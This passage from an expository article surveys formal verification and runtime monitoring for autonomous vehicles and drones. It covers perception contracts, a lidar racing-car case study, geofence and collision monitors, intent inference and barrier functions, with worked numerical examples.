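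In 2019 Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Mover also mentioned programs that describe road scenes for testing, and called extending these programs to verification an open challenge. Part of that extension now exists. Mitra and colleagues report that Scenic, a language for writing such scene descriptions, now supports statistical guarantees as well as tests, including for a full-scale autonomous vehicle. These guarantees are estimates from simulated runs, so they depend on how realistic the simulator is and on the mix of scenes chosen.

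The most interesting answer in the survey by Mitra and colleagues is the perception contract, which was not on the 2019 list. A perception contract bounds how far the network's estimate may be from the truth, without referring to the image. In the small example above, suppose the controller gets x from a camera, with an error of at most 0.2. Its command is then −0.5 times the estimate, and the next state is 0.5x plus or minus 0.1. Starting from [−1, 1], the range shrinks to ±0.6, then ±0.4, and approaches ±0.2. This proves that the whole loop is safe without defining a valid image.

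Somebody still has to show that the error stays below 0.2. Mitra and colleagues explain that tools for verifying networks can't prove this, because a contract compares the estimate with the true position, which is not an input to the network. Researchers instead check it on recorded or simulated data for which they know the true position. They can also adjust the conditions, as in work on automated landing, where they used contracts to find the ranges of sun angle and ambient light in which the system was safe.

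Conditions also change during a journey. *Scenario-Based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into scenarios and combines the results. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but an engineer still has to think of the scenarios and collect representative data for each.

Sankaranarayanan's argument therefore holds against proving the perception network itself correct, but it is weaker against proving the whole vehicle safe, because a contract lets that proof rely on a stated assumption about the network's error. The evidence for that assumption is statistical, and Mitra and colleagues warn that it is valid only while the vehicle stays within a narrow range of conditions.

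### A verified car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such proofs hold for a real vehicle, a small racing car that steers by lidar. The team was at the University of Pennsylvania and included Rajeev Alur. Lidar in a plain hallway is about the easiest kind of perception to model, because simple geometry is enough to calculate each beam's length from the car's position and heading.

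The researchers trained neural networks to steer a car at constant throttle, at speeds up to about 2.4 metres per second. The specification required the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range, to drive for seven seconds through a right-angle turn without coming within 30 cm of a wall. Their tool, Verisig, translates the network into a hybrid system and passes it to Flow*. Verisig could handle about 40 lidar beams, while the car's lidar has 1,081. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the computing time, so a faster network verifier alone would not have helped much.

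They trained twelve controllers that used 21 beams each, and verified ten of them. Then they drove all twelve in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times without. Added up from their results, the runs in which the car did not hit a wall were:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|
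| Ten verified | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

These counts favor the controllers, since the specification required 30 cm of clearance and the experiment counted only collisions. Even so, verified controllers crashed in a tenth of the runs under nearly ideal conditions and in more than a third of the runs in the ordinary hallway, where one controller crashed in all ten of its runs.

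Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembled the model. The counts only weakly support this, because the two unverified controllers did just as well with the surfaces covered. Two controllers are too few to show whether verification made a difference, but the drop from 90 to 64 safe runs is hard to dismiss.

The crashes do not contradict the proofs, because the model had no shiny surfaces. When a lidar beam hits such a surface at an angle, it may not return, and the lidar then registers open space where there is a wall. When the researchers made five beams fail at random near the corner in simulation, four of the controllers finished safely in 24% to 83% of runs. Knowing about the fault let the researchers reproduce it, but they still could not train a controller that coped with it.

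Mitra and colleagues describe a later attempt to model the missing beams. Researchers used real data to train a classifier that predicts which beams will fail, combined it with the ideal lidar model, and analysed the result with Verisig. A proof about that system covers reflections, as long as the beams in the real hallway fail as the classifier predicts.

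## Drones monitored in flight: guarantees that depend on wind, people and prediction

The racing cars crashed because the hallway contained something missing from the model. One response is runtime assurance, in which software watches a system as it runs and intervenes when it predicts a violation. In their 2019 paper, Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Mover called this an important alternative to proofs made before deployment. A monitor can work without analysing a large network or defining what counts as a valid image. They argued that the difficulty is predicting a failure early enough to prevent it.

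### Switching while there is still room

One established design is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It pairs a high-performing controller that may be too complex to verify, such as a neural network, with a less capable one that has a safety proof. A monitor switches to the backup when it predicts a failure, so the complex controller needs no proof. But the backup can rescue the system only from some states, so the monitor must switch before the system leaves them.

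A shield checks each command the controller sends to the plant and changes any that would lead to a violation. Researchers have also used shields in reinforcement learning to stop a network from trying dangerous actions while it learns by trial and error.

Both designs need a prediction, but a particular autopilot's behavior is hard to predict. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems and Applications to Geofence Enforcement*, Yoon, Chou and colleagues (2019) note that autopilots are often nonlinear and proprietary. Even the best tools of the time were too slow to compute the reachable states of the drone and autopilot together during a flight. The group, which included Sankaranarayanan, therefore checked only whether the drone's state was viable, meaning that some controller could still keep the drone safe. This check requires a model of the drone but not of its autopilot.

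Suppose a drone is 30 m from a fence, flying straight at it at 10 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m, so the state is viable. If the drone coasts for one second, it has 20 m left and still needs 25 m, and no controller can keep it inside. If it brakes at a m/s² for that second instead, it covers 10 − a/2 metres and slows to 10 − a. A safe stop then remains possible if

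(10 − a/2) + (10 − a)²/4 ≤ 30

which is true when a is about 0.95 or more. Yoon and colleagues call the set of commands that keep a safe future possible the control envelope. Here, for the next second, it runs from about 0.95 to 2 m/s² of braking.

A shield could use this envelope directly by replacing a command to coast with one to brake. The envelope is less useful to someone who can only watch the drone. At 30 m the monitor classifies the state as viable even if the autopilot will not brake, and it raises the alarm only when the last chance to stop is about to pass.

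Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a violation in this way. It can also raise a false alarm, because the wind may be milder than the worst case. They suggest making its predictions more accurate by considering only the range of commands that the real controller uses.

### Wind as leftover error

If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 1.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 33 m. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when the drone is 30 m from the fence. Even with full braking from that point, it would cross the fence at about 3 m/s.

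Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan explain that an environment model can describe such uncertainty in two ways. It can allow any disturbance within stated limits, as the insulin proofs did, or give each disturbance a probability, as the geofence study did. A geofence is a virtual boundary within which an air traffic authority allows a drone to fly. In the slides for *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, a talk on this work, Sankaranarayanan illustrated the need for monitoring with the shutdown of Gatwick airport and an attack on a Saudi oil facility.

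Yoon and colleagues started from Newton's laws and added an error term. For one direction of travel, with position x, speed v, commanded acceleration u and a time step δ of 0.4 seconds, the model is

x(t + δ) = x(t) + δv(t) + ½δ²u(t) + e(t + δ)

The error e is the part of the motion that Newton's laws don't predict. Some of it persists from one step to the next, so the researchers used linear regression to forecast each error from the previous four. They treated the rest as random, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that fitted their data very well.

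Wind, GPS error and modelling error all enter through these terms, and the model doesn't separate them. The size of the random term therefore reflects the weather during the part of the flight the researchers used for fitting. They estimated an average wind of about 3 m/s during the test flight but collected no detailed wind data. Refitting took less than a tenth of a second, so a drone could update its model in the air, but the model stayed fixed in this study.

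To check a future moment, the monitor uses a distance M chosen so that the combined random error has probability θ, say 99%, of staying within it. It moves the fence inwards by M and checks whether the best possible commands could keep the drone inside the smaller area. In the example, if M is 4 m, the drone has 26 m to stop in and the state still passes, but if M is 6 m, it has only 24 m and the alarm sounds. Passing the check proves that, in the model, some sequence of commands keeps the drone inside the original fence at that moment with probability at least θ. For a straight fence, the best commands are always at their limits, so the check is simple arithmetic. The monitor can also find the largest θ for which the state passes, which gives a measure of risk.

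Each check covers a single moment, so a drone that could leave the area and return before that moment would pass. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran 30 monitors in parallel, one for each step up to 12 seconds ahead.

The researchers tested the monitors on recordings of a Talon drone that flew over the Pawnee National Grassland in Colorado in 2017. They fitted the model to 800 seconds of the flight and drew 250 random fences through the airspace for the rest of the flight. The monitors missed fewer than 1% of the violations and had a false-alarm rate below 0.3%.

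These rates are the monitor's measured accuracy on one flight in one day's weather, so they don't show how it would perform in a gale. The acceleration limit of 2 m/s² also came from the recordings, and the drone may be able to manoeuvre harder than that.

### Six seconds of warning

A viability monitor ignores what the drone is actually doing with its controls. Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2020), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, tried to infer it. Their monitor receives a drone's position and velocity every 0.4 seconds but not its steering, and it works as follows:

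1. It keeps a list of possible turn rates, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every measurement.
2. For each turn rate, it looks up a set containing every position the model could reach in 2, 4 or 6 seconds.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the turn rates whose sets touch an obstacle. The total is an upper bound on the probability of a collision at that time.

Computing a reachable set took up to about 14 seconds on average, far too slow to do in flight. But the model behaves the same way wherever the drone is and whichever way it faces, so the group covered all the cases it needed with 5,600 computations done in advance. In flight, the monitor only has to move and rotate the stored sets, and a prediction takes about a tenth of a second.

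Chou and colleagues replayed 200 stretches of the Talon flight, half of them straight and half curved, with imaginary obstacles 5 m across. The monitor reported a collision if the bound reached 95%. Averaged over straight and curved flight, the results were:

| Warning time | Real collisions flagged | False alarms, obstacle 10 m from path | 20 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
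| 4 s | 100% | 99.5% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 10% |

The monitor made no mistakes with a 2-second warning, but the drone in the fence example needs 5 seconds to stop. In 2 seconds it could swerve about 4 m sideways, which might clear an obstacle 5 m across but would not help with a fence. A 6-second warning leaves time to brake, but nearly every obstacle within 50 m of the flight path triggers it. An operator who got that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

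The false alarms come from the group's assumption that the drone's turn rate can change by a limited amount at each step. Over 15 steps, those changes spread the reachable set widely. A tighter limit would reduce false alarms, but a drone that exceeded it could leave the computed set.

The upper bound combines a proof with an estimate. Each set contains every position the model can reach from the given turn rate, within the assumed limits. The probabilities of the turn rates are estimates from a finite list, and the limits on measurement error and disturbances cover only about 99% of cases. The 100% detection rate was measured on these 200 stretches.

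The group also tried random simulation, which caught 69% of collisions on straight paths 2 seconds ahead but only 3% at 6 seconds. They attribute the missed collisions to samples that fail to hit the obstacle. The 95% threshold probably contributed too, because even an accurate estimate of the chance of hitting a small target 6 seconds ahead will rarely be that high. With a lower threshold, simulation would have caught more collisions but might also have raised more false alarms.

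### Guessing the destination

Knowing a drone's destination may help a lot in predicting where it will turn next, while its recent path helps little. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2021), in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*, divided a map into cells and labelled a few regions. Each possible intent is a list of regions to visit and regions to avoid. With five regions there are 2⁵ = 32 intents, which the monitor initially treats as equally likely.

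It then watches how the robot moves, on the assumption that robots usually take efficient routes. If the robot has intent φ, the probability that it moves to a neighbouring cell c is proportional to

exp(−β × (cost of moving to c + cheapest cost of completing φ from c))

where β sets how strictly the robot keeps to the cheapest route. At β = 0 it wanders at random, and at very large β it never takes a detour. Researchers call this noisy rationality.

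Suppose a robot may be heading for A or B, and β is 1. Going left has a total cost of 10 if its goal is A and 12 if its goal is B, while going right has a total cost of 12 for A and 10 for B. A robot heading for A then goes left 88% of the time, and one heading for B goes left 12% of the time. If both goals start out equally likely, one step to the left raises the probability of A to 88%. The monitor then averages this estimate with an even split, giving the even split a weight of 30%. This lowers the probability of A to 77% and lets the monitor respond quickly if the robot's goal changes.

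The same mixing limits long forecasts. The simulated robot may choose a new intent at every step, so after ten steps the intent inferred at the start has about 3% of the weight (0.7¹⁰). Yoon and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that accounting for how intents persist would improve accuracy.

They tested the method on computer-generated paths and on recordings of people walking between five goals in a room. Predictions ten steps ahead were correct nearly 70% of the time, and accuracy was similar for people and generated paths. The test was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it gave the robot's true cell a probability of at least 1%, and up to 100 cells could meet that threshold at once. That may be good enough for keeping a robot out of people's way, but it falls far short of guaranteeing that the robot will avoid them.

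In his talk, Sankaranarayanan said that intents "vastly improve" on extrapolating past movement. The 2021 paper does not compare the two methods on the same data, so it cannot show how large the improvement is. He also named two drawbacks of the approach: simplified robot dynamics and a restrictive language for intents. The first matters for drones because a robot modeled on a grid has no momentum, so the optimal route may require a turn that a drone flying at 10 m/s cannot make.

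The second drawback is that "visit these regions and avoid those" cannot express a continuing task, such as patrolling between two rooms. *Temporal Logic-Based Intent Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2023) addressed this with two levels of inference. The lower level predicts the next region a person is heading for. The upper level compares the sequence of regions with a set of possible missions, which can go on forever. A "default" mission allows any behaviour, in case none of the others fits.

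The data came from the same recordings of people, including visitors and workers with set tasks. The monitor identified people's roles from fairly short observations and was effective at predicting the next three goals of those who behaved rationally. This approach can describe a much wider range of intents, but it still uses simplified dynamics and requires someone to write down the missions in advance. The monitor has little basis for predicting what a person will do if their behaviour fits only the default mission.

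### Drivers who brake for their own reasons

Sankaranarayanan has also tried to model people at the controls. In 2022 he, Emily Jensen and colleagues asked volunteers to drive around obstacles in a realistic simulator. The researchers described each driver by a risk field, which gives every situation a number for how close it is to a crash or to leaving the road. In the model, drivers become less likely to choose an action as its risk rises. The researchers found the risk field that best explained the recorded driving and used it to predict where the car would go.

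The predictions were highly accurate for up to 20 seconds, compared with 6 seconds in the drone study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a car on a road with known obstacles has far fewer places to go than a drone in open air. The model did not capture how drivers speed up and slow down in response to road conditions. This is a serious gap for a safety monitor, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

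A related pilot study with six drivers used risk fields to estimate whether a driver had noticed an obstacle. A monitor could use such an estimate to warn only drivers who seem unaware, but six people are too few to show how reliable the estimate would be.

### Which part of the landing failed?

When a flight breaks its specification, engineers need to know at which stage it failed. A single robustness score for a whole landing measures only how badly it failed. In 2024 Sebastian Schirmer, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced temporal behavior trees, which build a specification out of smaller tasks, in the style of the behavior trees that many robot programmers use.

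Suppose a drone must approach a ship, hover above the deck and then descend. The method divides the recorded flight into segments, matches each to a task, and chooses the division that gives the best overall score. If the drone drifted while hovering, the hover segment gets a negative score even if the approach and descent were perfect. Finding the best division of a long recording is slow, so the researchers developed faster approximations with guarantees on the result.

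They applied the method to an automated system for landing a drone on a ship, and to novices who flew a simulated aircraft through a series of waypoints. In both cases they analyzed each flight after it ended. The result describes one recorded run, so it doesn't predict how the next landing will go, but an engineer can use it to see which part of the system to fix.

### Barriers against failure

Some of Sankaranarayanan's recent work aims to give mathematical guarantees about systems as they run. A barrier function assigns a number to every state: zero or less for starting states, and more than zero for unsafe ones. If the number can never rise above zero under the system's rules of motion, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one.

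For the drone and the fence, one barrier function is the stopping distance minus the distance left:

B = v²/4 − d

At 30 m and 10 m/s, B is 25 − 30 = −5. Full braking keeps B constant, because every metre the drone travels also takes a metre off its stopping distance. Coasting for a second raises B to +5. A controller that brakes fully whenever B reaches zero will therefore never cross the fence. This proof involves no probability, but it depends on the assumed braking rate. If the drone can brake at only 1.5 m/s², B rises even under full braking.

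A function that engineers use this way to correct commands during operation is called a control barrier function. Good ones are hard to find for nonlinear systems, and methods that need little computation tend to produce overcautious ones. In the example, a barrier based on braking of only 1 m/s² would make the drone start slowing 50 m from the fence, twice the necessary distance.

In 2025 Rameez Wajid and Sankaranarayanan proposed using several functions in succession. Each one takes effect only after those before it have failed, so the system interferes less with the normal controller. Their method also guarantees a minimum time between switches, to stop the controller from switching rapidly back and forth between commands. They demonstrated the method in numerical examples with fixed obstacles, not on a drone in real wind.

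Random wind requires a different kind of barrier, because a strong enough gust could make any controller fail. In 2025, Masoumeh Ghanbarpour, Guillaume Berger and Sankaranarayanan used supermartingales, functions whose average future value never exceeds their present value, to address this problem. Suppose such a function is never negative, starts at 0.02 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. The chance of reaching an unsafe state is then at most 2%, because a 10% chance, for example, would raise the average to at least 0.1. Their method finds a controller together with the function that bounds its risk over a limited time. Letting the function change with time gives tighter bounds.

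Sankaranarayanan had earlier helped extend such bounds to unlimited time. *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020), which he wrote with Shenghua Feng and others, first finds a time after which the remaining chance of failure is negligible. It then uses a second method to bound the chance of failure before that time. Adding the two gives a bound on the chance of failure over all future time.

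These bounds are mathematically proved, unlike the accuracy rates from the Talon flight. For a real drone, somebody would still have to compare the random disturbances in the equations with measured wind.
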